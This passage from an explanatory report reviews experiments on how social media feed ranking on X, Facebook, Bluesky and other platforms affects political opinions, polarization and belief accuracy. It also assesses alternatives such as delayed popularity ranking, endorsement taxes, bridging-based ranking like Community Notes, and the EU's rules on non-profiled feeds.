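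The researchers could separate the effect of ranking from that of prolific authors by repeating the experiment with two pools of posts, one with a single post per author and one written mostly by a few authors. A platform could run a similar test by randomly giving users a ranked or a chronological feed, asking them how common various opinions and behaviours were among its users, and comparing the answers with its records. If both groups were equally wrong, the ranking would not be the main cause of their mistakes.

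## Whether changing the ranking changes what people believe

Several research teams have randomly assigned people different feeds and compared their views afterward. The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes, but newer experiments, mostly on X, have found some effects. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers changed the feeds in different ways and asked about different things. Only a few teams checked whether people's beliefs became more or less accurate.

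### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed, called For You, and a chronological one, called Following. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without X's involvement, which they report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, asked which feed they normally used, and paid them to spend seven weeks that summer on a feed assigned at random. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed surveys before and after. About 85% of them said they had stuck to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

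About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on for those people and turning it off for everyone else. The Facebook and Instagram experiments had only tested turning it off.

Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The researchers used a language model to classify the posts.

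| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Median likes per post | 40 | 933 |
| Posts from news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The algorithm cut posts from news organizations by more than half and showed more entertainment and activism. It raised the share of conservative posts more than the share of liberal ones, although liberal posts were about twice as common in both feeds.

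The next table gives participants' opinions after the seven weeks.

| Opinion | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
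| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Turning the algorithm on moved opinions to the right on all three measures, by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 9) for policy priorities such as inflation, immigration and crime, 5.5 points (roughly 1 to 10) for the Trump investigations and 7.4 points (roughly 2 to 13) for Zelensky. The intervals are wide because only 1,206 participants started with the chronological feed. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations.

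Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. The estimate for the same index was 0.02 standard deviations, precise enough to make a leftward shift of more than about 0.03 unlikely. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarization or on which party people identified with.

The people who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up with much the same opinions as those who had used it all along, as we would expect if the algorithm changes opinions mostly in the first weeks. However, the two groups had originally chosen different feeds, so their opinions could be similar for other reasons.

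### Why turning it off may not reverse the effect

Gauthier and colleagues argue that the algorithm changes whom people follow. They collected data on which accounts 2,387 participants followed at the end of the experiment. People who had turned the algorithm on were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts than those who had stayed with the chronological feed, and the increase was clearest for accounts run by conservative activists. They found no significant change in whether people followed liberal accounts or news outlets.

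A user who switches to a chronological feed still sees posts from the accounts they discovered through the algorithm and then followed. Someone who has used For You for years probably follows many such accounts. Participants who turned the algorithm off didn't significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

The researchers checked this by examining participants' chronological feeds after the experiment, whichever feed they had been using. Among people who started with the chronological feed, seven weeks with the algorithm increased the share of posts from conservative accounts by 9 percentage points, from about 15% to 24%. There had been no such difference before the experiment. The result is imprecise, with a confidence interval of about 3 to 16 points, because only 599 participants supplied feed data at the end.

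This finding complicates the view that users' own choices matter more than the ranking. Studies that compare the two usually count the accounts a person follows as that person's own choice, but an earlier ranking may have led them to some of those accounts.

The account-following explanation remains uncertain because the researchers did not randomize whom people followed. They cannot tell how much of the change in opinions came from new follows and how much came directly from seven weeks of different posts. People had also chosen their original feed, and those who picked the chronological one were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the results, but a less visible trait, such as a desire for control, could have affected both their choice of feed and their reaction to the algorithm.

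The effects seem to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. The results also come from one platform in one summer. An algorithm that favoured other content, or the same algorithm in another country, might shift opinions differently. Whether an investigation is acceptable is a matter of opinion, so these results don't show whether the algorithm made people better or worse informed.

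### Moving hostile posts up and down

Turning X's algorithm on or off did not change how people felt about the other party, but changing the ranking of posts that express antidemocratic attitudes did. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered the For You feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the United States during the 2024 election campaign. *Science* published a later version in 2025.

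A browser extension sent each participant's X feed to the researchers' server, where a language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the experiment began.

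The experiment lasted ten days, and nobody's feed changed for the first three. For the remaining seven, the researchers pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more hostile posts from the participant's own political side for others. Each group had its own control group.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
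| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed afterwards (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Each effect on warmth is barely statistically significant. But warmth changed by similar amounts in opposite directions in the two separate groups, which makes the overall result more convincing than either effect alone. The effects on anger and sadness appeared in short surveys inside the feed but not in the survey afterwards, so they probably faded quickly. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth only one day after the experiment ended, so that change might have faded too.

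A larger experiment found a smaller effect that lasted through months of use. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five alternative rankings for six months around the 2024 US election on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer. The rankings promoted constructive posts, added reliable news or replaced some political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties or to challenge stereotypes.

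On average, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, which included a 1.5-point fall in the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one. All five estimates showed a reduction, but only two were statistically significant on their own. None of the rankings significantly improved people's knowledge of the news, not even the one that filled up to 15% of the feed with posts from credible news organizations.

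### Testing the accuracy of beliefs

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, tested more directly whether ranking affects what people get right. They reached the same main conclusions in a 2026 version with the same title.

In the first stage, 497 people in the United States voted on 72 short posts, which the researchers had adapted from real ones. The posts covered six topics, with six arguments on each side. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were forecasts that the S&P 500 share index would end July 2023 lower than it was at the end of January, that the month would be the hottest July on record, and that President Biden's approval rating would be above 44% at the end of the month. Only the forecast about the heat came true.

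In the second stage, 995 other people gave their view on each topic as a number from 0 to 100, read three of its posts, and gave their view again. They did this in or before June 2023, when nobody knew how the forecasts would turn out. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five rules for choosing the posts:

- **Random:** three posts picked at random.
- **Engagement:** the three posts with the most upvotes and downvotes combined.
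- **Personalized engagement:** the three posts with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side.
- **Bridging:** the three posts with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes.
- **Intelligence-based:** posts that the other side upvoted and the reader's own side tended to pass over.

The researchers measured a forecast's error as the squared distance between the person's answer and the outcome, which was 100 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who moved from 60 to 70 on the question about the hottest July would have reduced their error from 1,600 to 900. The researchers also calculated the error of the group's average answer.

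On average, personalized engagement ranking led to the least accurate forecasts and the least agreement on questions of opinion. Participants still rated its posts as more insightful than those under any other ranking rule, and gave them more upvotes.

A likely reason is that people mostly upvote what they already believe. In the first stage, a post had a 57% chance of being upvoted if it agreed with the person's existing view and a 24% chance if it disagreed. The posts with the most upvotes from one political side therefore tend to match what that side already thinks.

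Engagement ranking without personalization had very different results. Burton and colleagues compared two rules at a time by repeatedly drawing a group of 100 people from each and counting how often one group improved more than the other. The table shows how often the group with the intelligence-based rule improved more, where 50% would mean no difference.

| Intelligence-based rule compared with | Accuracy of the group's average | Average accuracy of individuals |
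|---|---|---|
| Random | 67% | 80% |
| Personalized engagement | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | 57% | 59% |
| Engagement | 17% | 25% |

The intelligence-based rule was designed to improve accuracy, and it beat every other rule except plain engagement. Plain engagement beat it 83% of the time for groups and 75% of the time for individuals. The feed participants liked best made them less accurate. Plain engagement seems to have helped them most, although they found its posts less civil and more emotional than those in any other feed.

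*Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, attributes the less accurate beliefs to engagement-based ranking in general, but the 2024 results support this only for the personalized version. Ranking by a simple count of everyone's votes, which is closer to popularity-based ranking, did well.

The percentages in the table are weaker evidence than they appear. Each rule had about 200 participants, so each group of 100 included half of them, and groups under the same rule shared many members. If two rules had the same effect on a question, the one in the left column would still score 80% or more about one time in five. The researchers also found that the effects varied greatly by topic, and each figure averages three forecasts, so a clear benefit on one forecast could hide a clear harm on another.

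Three forecasts are too few to show that a ranking rule helps people find the truth. Two of the three events did not happen, so a rule that by chance favoured sceptical posts would have looked accurate, but it could have looked poor with different forecasts. The experiment gives good reason to suspect that personalized engagement ranking and plain engagement ranking affect beliefs differently, but it doesn't establish that plain engagement ranking is generally accurate.

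### Beliefs about other users

The field studies of what people believe about other users could not isolate the effect of ranking. William Brady's team isolated it in an experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the team recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans for eight weeks around the 2024 election and randomly gave each person an engagement-based feed, a chronological one, or one that limited the influence of extreme users.

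The engagement-based feed showed roughly 37% more morally outraged and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. People who used the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also came to underestimate how inappropriate other people found toxic posts.

This is some of the clearest evidence that ranking can make people's beliefs about others less accurate. A related study, *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, found that an engagement-based algorithm made participants overestimate how normal it was to post moral and emotional political content. On Bluesky, the engagement-based feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared over the eight weeks. Bluesky's users lean left, so the effect might differ on a more politically mixed platform.

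### Why the results differ

The table compares these experiments with the best-known Facebook and Instagram experiment, in which Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Feelings about the other party | Other opinions and beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram: algorithm off | 3 months | No effect found | No effect found |
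| Gauthier and colleagues | X: algorithm off | 7 weeks | No effect found | No effect found |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X: algorithm on | 7 weeks | No effect found | Policy opinions moved right |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X: fewer or more hostile posts | 7 days | Warmer with fewer, colder with more | – |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X: more constructive posts or news | 6 months | Slightly less polarized | No effect found on news knowledge |
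| Northwestern University | Bluesky: engagement-based feed instead of chronological | 8 weeks | – | Less accurate about other users |
| Burton and colleagues | Three posts per topic, chosen by five rules | One session | – | Accuracy varied with the rule |

The results depend partly on whether the algorithm was turned on or off. Turning it off had no detectable effect on the political attitudes of Facebook, Instagram or X users, while turning it on changed X users' opinions. The Facebook and Instagram results therefore don't rule out that the algorithms had influenced users earlier. Nobody has tested turning the algorithm on for those platforms, so we don't know whether it would have an effect.

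The direction of the change cannot explain everything, because people who were already using X's algorithm warmed to the other party when they saw fewer hostile posts. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook, it roughly halved uncivil content but also showed people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Piccardi and colleagues changed how many hostile posts people saw and left most of the feed alone. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the team behind the five alternative rankings, similarly argues that the Facebook and Instagram experiments probably found no effect because they tested different algorithms.

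The results also depend on what researchers measure. Seven weeks of X's algorithm changed opinions about an investigation and a war but not about the parties. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues are easier to change than political identities. Hostility is also easier to change than identity, since a week of different posts changed how warmly people felt about the other party.

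About half the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political, compared with about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020. The studies classified posts differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a change in ranking altered far more political content on X than on Facebook.

Longer experiments did not find larger effects. The clearest change in people's feelings came after seven days, while the three-month experiment found none. Short duration alone probably doesn't explain why the Facebook and Instagram experiments found no effects, but long experiments are still needed to learn whether effects last.

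Some of the apparent conflict also comes from limited precision. The 2020 experiment that reduced like-minded posts ruled out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Stray and colleagues found an effect less than a quarter of that size, so both results could be right.

All these experiments changed the feeds of only a few people. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarization more, because less polarized people share less polarizing posts and people who write posts would adapt to the new ranking. That is plausible, but they might also learn to exploit the new ranking, which would weaken the effect. Facebook's 2018 update changed the ranking for almost everyone, but it was not a randomized experiment.

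### Popularity or content that happens to be popular

Most of these results concern the content of posts more than their popularity. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts regardless of how many likes they had. The alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested also selected posts by their content or publisher.

Popularity ranking could still spread hostility by promoting political posts in general, without favouring the hostile ones. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than non-political ones, but that hostile political posts got no more than other political posts. About a third of the political posts in their participants' feeds were hostile.

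The X experiment changed several things besides popularity. The median post had 23 times as many likes in the algorithmic feed as in the chronological one, but the algorithmic feed also included accounts that users didn't follow, fewer news organizations and more conservative posts. Any of these differences could have changed people's opinions.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that X's algorithm promotes engaging political posts, which in this case happened to be more conservative. If so, the same ranking could push opinions to the left on a platform where liberal posts were more engaging. Alternatively, X may have favoured conservative posts for reasons unrelated to engagement. Gauthier and colleagues cite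 an earlier study's finding that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, so his ownership cannot be the whole explanation.

The plain engagement rule in the experiment by Burton and colleagues is the closest these studies come to testing popularity itself. It gave every reader the same posts, chosen only by counting votes, and did better on accuracy than the rules that used political leanings. But it counted downvotes as well as upvotes, so a post could reach the feed because many people had downvoted it, while most platforms have no downvote button.

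Readers' votes in the second stage also did not affect what later readers saw, so the experiment tested only the first half of the loop behind social confirmation bias. The other experiments changed too few feeds to test the second half. The results therefore neither confirm nor refute Dasaratha and He's prediction that popular falsehoods can sustain themselves.

### An experiment on whole communities

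A decisive experiment would change the ranking for everyone in a community, including the people who write and endorse the posts. Researchers would need many communities with few links between them, such as separate discussion groups on the same platform. They would randomly assign each community a ranking that weights popularity lightly or heavily. They would also randomly choose whether to count all endorsements or cap the number from each user, which would show how much influence the most engaged users have.

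Everyone would discuss the same questions from the first post onwards, and these would need definite answers that people couldn't look up. Short-term forecasts like those of Burton and colleagues would work, and wouldn't require anyone to spread known falsehoods. The researchers would measure beliefs before, during and after the discussion, and keep every post to compare what people saw with everything that was posted.

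The four views predict different results:

| View | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Popularity ranking pools knowledge | Communities with the heavy weight are more accurate |
| Popular falsehoods sustain themselves | With the heavy weight, some communities settle on the right answer and others on the wrong one, depending on the early posts |
| The most engaged users skew the ranking | Capping each user's endorsements changes the answers |
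| Users' own choices matter more | The answers barely differ between conditions |

Weighting popularity heavily in the ranking could leave average accuracy unchanged if it helped some communities and misled others, so the researchers would have to compare communities with one another as well as comparing averages. Even when an outcome surprised everyone, disagreement between communities that had started with different posts would be evidence that early luck had affected their beliefs.

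The test would not need a huge number of communities. In Dasaratha and He's simulations with ten-story feeds, popularity ranking at full strength led to a misleading outcome 28% of the time, while ranking just below the threshold never did. With 20 communities in each condition, we would expect about six to settle on the wrong answer under the heavy weight and none under the light one. If the weight had no effect, a gap that large would appear only about 2% of the time. Real communities would vary more than simulated ones, so the researchers would probably need to repeat the test with several questions.

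## Whether a different ranking would give people a better sample

Nobody has yet run an experiment testing an alternative ranking on whole communities, so the case for any alternative rests on mathematical models, smaller experiments and a system that X and Meta already use to choose fact-checking notes. Some proposals change when popularity starts to count, how much it counts or whose approval counts, and others let users leave the ranked feed. None would turn a feed into a random sample.

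### Random posts first, popular posts later

In Dasaratha and He's model, popularity ranking does harm early, when a few unlucky posts can decide the outcome, so they suggest that the platform fill feeds at random while a question is new (λ = 0) and entirely by popularity later (λ = 1). *Learning from Viral Information* proves that with enough users and a long enough random stage, true stories' share of popularity will almost certainly end up close to the highest level that any constant λ could produce.

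In the example with seven stories per feed, 55% of them true, that share settles near 59% under random selection. With λ at 1, the tipping point is 48%, so a platform that switches at 59% will usually see the share climb to 88%. The plan fails if bad luck leaves the share below the tipping point at the switch, or drags it below soon afterwards. If everyone follows the majority in their feed, a rough calculation gives these risks:

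| Users before the switch | Chance of a misleading outcome |
|---|---|
| 100 | 17% |
| 500 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% |

When the platform should switch depends on how accurate the stories are, which it doesn't know. If only 51% were true, random selection would leave true stories just above the tipping point, and the platform would need about 25 times as many users for the same level of safety. It would also have to count posts that repeat the same press release as one story.

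The proof assumes that the platform fixes the length of the random stage in advance, so it doesn't cover a platform that watches the discussion and ends that stage once one side is ahead. But the platform never has to judge which posts are true. Dasaratha and He suggest that regulators could limit viral content early in a discussion and relax the limit later.

Early readers get a worse sample so that later readers can get a better one. In the example, only 61% of early readers see a true majority, compared with over 99% of readers after popularity ranking begins. Selecting posts at random on a real platform would also fill feeds with spam and posts that don't interest the reader, so the platform would need another filter, which could have its own biases. A long delay before popularity ranking begins could also take up most of the short time that a story stays current.

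The method also relies on most posts being right. If false posts outnumber true ones, a longer random stage makes the wrong answer more certain. A coordinated campaign could exploit this by flooding the pool with false posts, because random selection gives every post the same chance of being shown, however few people endorse it.

### A tax on endorsements

Germano and colleagues would leave the ranking to the platform and change what it pays for. In their model, a higher endorsement weight η brings more engagement but also more clicks on extreme items. They propose a charge for each endorsement, so that a profit-seeking platform maximizes

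*clicks + endorsements − tax × endorsements*

Under the tax, raising η increases the platform's tax bill as well as engagement. They conclude that a higher tax leads the platform to choose a lower η, which reduces misinformation and polarization by their measures. The government wouldn't have to ban likes, prescribe an algorithm or decide which posts are false.

Taken literally, though, the model implies a sudden switch instead of a gradual decline. Each user clicks on exactly one item, so η can change the number of endorsements but not the number of clicks. Suppose 100 users make 20 endorsements under a low η and 30 under a high one. If every click or endorsement is worth 1 to the platform, the total is 120 under the low η and 130 under the high one.

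| Tax per endorsement | Platform's gain, low η | Platform's gain, high η |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 130 |
| 0.5 | 110 | 115 |
| 1.5 | 90 | 85 |

The platform keeps η high until the tax exceeds the value of an endorsement, then wants it as low as possible. The model leaves out anything that would make this response gradual, such as each extra endorsement being worth less than the last. A government would therefore need a fair idea of what endorsements are worth, and platforms would have a reason to understate their value.

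Germano and colleagues accept that a tax on all endorsements would be too broad, because none is needed on subjects such as sport and entertainment, where moderate users endorse posts as readily as extreme users do. They suggest taxing only some categories, such as politics and health, but then somebody has to decide which posts are political.

They also expect that a platform might make up for lost engagement with more personalization. This increases polarization in their model, so regulators might have to control personalization too. Platforms could also rely more on replies and viewing time, which a tax on likes and reposts would not cover.

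Facebook's 2018 update is the closest thing to a test, but it raised η instead of lowering it, and it doesn't show how a company would respond to a tax.

### Promoting posts that both sides approve of

Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that win approval from groups that usually disagree. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes perhaps the simplest rule, which ranks each item by its approval rate in the group that approves of it least. Pol.is, an online tool for public consultations, instead multiplies an item's approval rates in two groups, according to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026).

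The choice of rule matters. Suppose 100 people on the left and 100 on the right vote on three posts:

| Post | Left approves | Right approves | Total approvals | Lowest rate | Product of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 20% | 118 | 20% | 20% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 100 | 50% | 25% |
| C | 75% | 40% | 115 | 40% | 30% |

Post A ranks first by total approvals but last under both bridging rules. The lowest-rate rule puts B first, while multiplication puts C first. Under either rule, a very active group can't get a post to the top alone, which addresses the worry about the most engaged users.

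The largest working example is X's Community Notes. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). As Laprevotte (2026) explains in *Needs More Ratings*, the core of the system fits a formula to all the ratings:

*predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)*

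The viewpoints are numbers that the system infers from who agrees with whom. Suppose the average rating is 0.5 and two equally generous camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. If one camp rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, a note viewpoint of 0.5 fully accounts for the difference, so the note's helpfulness is 0. If both camps rate it 1, its viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.5. X publishes a note only if its helpfulness is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is within 0.5 of zero, and it meets some other conditions.

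Meta adopted X's algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025, and YouTube and TikTok have piloted similar features. All of these features select notes to attach to posts. Bridging has been tested far less as a way to rank the feed itself.

Requiring agreement makes the system slow and selective. According to Laprevotte, X publishes 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and Meta publishes 6%. Part of the delay comes from a safeguard that pulls each note's helpfulness towards zero, as if it had about nine extra ratings of zero. A note whose real ratings average 0.6 needs 18 of them to pass, and one averaging 0.5 needs 36.

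Many notes never get that many ratings. In a reconstruction of the system, Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that met every condition of the core model except the helpfulness threshold. A third would eventually pass if further ratings were as good as the existing ones. But among those at least six months old, 69% had received no more qualifying ratings after the third day.

The delay makes notes less effective. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, cite research in which notes attached within 12 hours cut reposts by about 50%, while notes attached after about 48 hours cut them by less than 10%. A correction that arrives after most people have seen a post does little to stop the post's early popularity from making it still more popular.

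### Does cross-group approval track truth?

The notes that get published are usually accurate. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and others in which small, politically balanced crowds matched professional fact-checkers.

It is much less certain that an accurate note will get published. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found that X published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud but only 12.6% of notes about Ukraine and Russia. Notes about elections and Gaza also had low publication rates, because the two camps disagree about what is misleading. Some of these gaps may reflect the quality of the notes, but the rule blocks even a correct note if one camp rejects it. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of crowd fact-checking across languages, describes the same danger for contentious but verifiable claims.

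*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compared bridging with X's earlier majority-based system and described a trade-off between coverage and agreement. Under a majority rule, one camp can get a note approved without the other's support. Bridging prevents this but leaves more notes undecided. A feed that ranked posts by bridging would show fewer one-sided claims, but also fewer true claims that one side refuses to accept.

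*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* tested whether bridging rewards vague statements that everybody can read in their own way. In four sets of Pol.is data, vaguer statements won no more cross-group support than clearer ones, and sometimes less.

Agreement is also less informative if people start aiming for it. In September 2022, X (then Twitter) began scoring Community Notes volunteers on whether their ratings matched each note's final outcome, and required a minimum score before they could write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters in the minority camp then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

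The researchers interpret this as people rating strategically to keep their privileges. They had no comparison group exempt from the rule, and Elon Musk bought the company that October, so other changes could have contributed. If they are right, the reward weakened the independence that makes a crowd's judgement useful. Manipulation is another risk. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5–20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes.

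### Five rankings against the default

For the six-month Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to intercept roughly the first 50 posts that Facebook, X or Reddit sent to a participant's computer. A research server then reordered, replaced or added posts. The control group's posts went through the same server unchanged, with the same half-second delay, so a slower feed could not explain any difference between the groups.

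Two of the rankings promoted posts whose wording showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and one of them also demoted insults and outrage. Both had "bridging" in their names, but neither used approval from people in different groups. A third ranking replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes, such as a conservative supporting a Democrat. A fourth added news from 95 reliable outlets.

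"Diverse Approval" came closest to true bridging. It replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both an average Republican and an average Democrat to find valuable, interesting and engaging. No actual Republicans or Democrats voted on the posts, and the researchers did not systematically check the model's ratings.

The table shows each ranking's effect compared with the default. Survey results are in standard deviations and time is in minutes per day. A dagger marks effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

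| Ranking | Affective polarization | User experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Constructive up, toxic down | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† |
| Challenging stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† |
| Added news | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 |
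| All five together | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† |

The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance and combined two of them into the user-experience index. Polarization, user experience and active time changed significantly. There was no significant change in well-being, negative emotions, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, beliefs about the other party's support for violence, or knowledge of the news. General trust in people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

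The evidence for less polarization is fairly weak. Its p-value is about 0.02, while a strict correction for ten outcomes would require a p-value below 0.005. The decline in user experience would meet that threshold. The correction may be too strict, since most of the rankings were designed to reduce polarization and all five estimates are in the same direction. But the 1.5-point fall in the warmth gap between the parties isn't significant at the 5% level by itself.

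The paper may also overstate the time effects for all five rankings together. Those figures match, to within rounding, its separate figures for the two constructive-post rankings combined. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives a fall of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and a rise of 0.13 on X. For Reddit, the paper reports a fall of 0.20 minutes, but the five estimates average a fall of only 0.12.

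Diverse Approval cut time on X by about a sixth, which a company would probably notice. Its effect on polarization was not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit as large as the one from adding news. A mathematical model in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some trade-off is hard to avoid. When the recommender system took account of a wider circle of each user's contacts, opinions formed fewer clusters, but the posts matched users' own opinions less closely.

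The result on news knowledge is the most relevant to what people learn. Participants judged whether five recent headlines were true, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from −0.11 to +0.07 standard deviations. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, at least from changing desktop feeds while phone feeds stay the same. In the experiment by Burton and colleagues, the ranking designed for accuracy did beat personalized engagement ranking, but not a plain vote count.

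### Letting users choose

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users some say in how their feeds are ranked. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. The first platforms had to comply from August 2023.

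The law doesn't say what should replace profiling. Meta offered chronological feeds, which still favour people who post a lot. TikTok offered a feed of videos that are popular locally and around the world, so a TikTok user who opts out moves from engagement-based ranking to something much closer to pure popularity-based ranking. This removes the separation between groups, but it also shows everyone videos that became popular through the same early luck.

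The right to choose a feed that isn't based on profiling is less useful if that feed is hard to reach. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the alternative feeds on Facebook and Instagram easier for Dutch users to reach, and to stop the apps from switching people back to the profiled feed. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had brought the case.

YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reported in 2026 that 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 44% prefer algorithmic feeds and 38% prefer chronological ones. Heavy users may have grown used to the algorithm, or people who like what it shows them may spend more time online.

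Stated preferences overstate how many people would switch. Only about a quarter of the participants in the 2023 experiment on X had been using the chronological feed, although it was always available. Switching may also change little, because people keep following the accounts they started following while using the algorithm.

A minority who switched could still help everyone else, because their endorsements would depend less on what was already popular. Suppose some users in the example with seven stories see random posts, the rest see posts chosen purely by popularity, and everyone follows the majority in their own feed. The misleading steady state disappears once about 21% of endorsements come from users with random feeds.

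A chronological feed is not a random sample, so the real figure could be much higher. The figure also measures a share of endorsements rather than of people, and the heaviest users probably supply far more than their share of endorsements. Those users are also the most likely to keep the algorithm.
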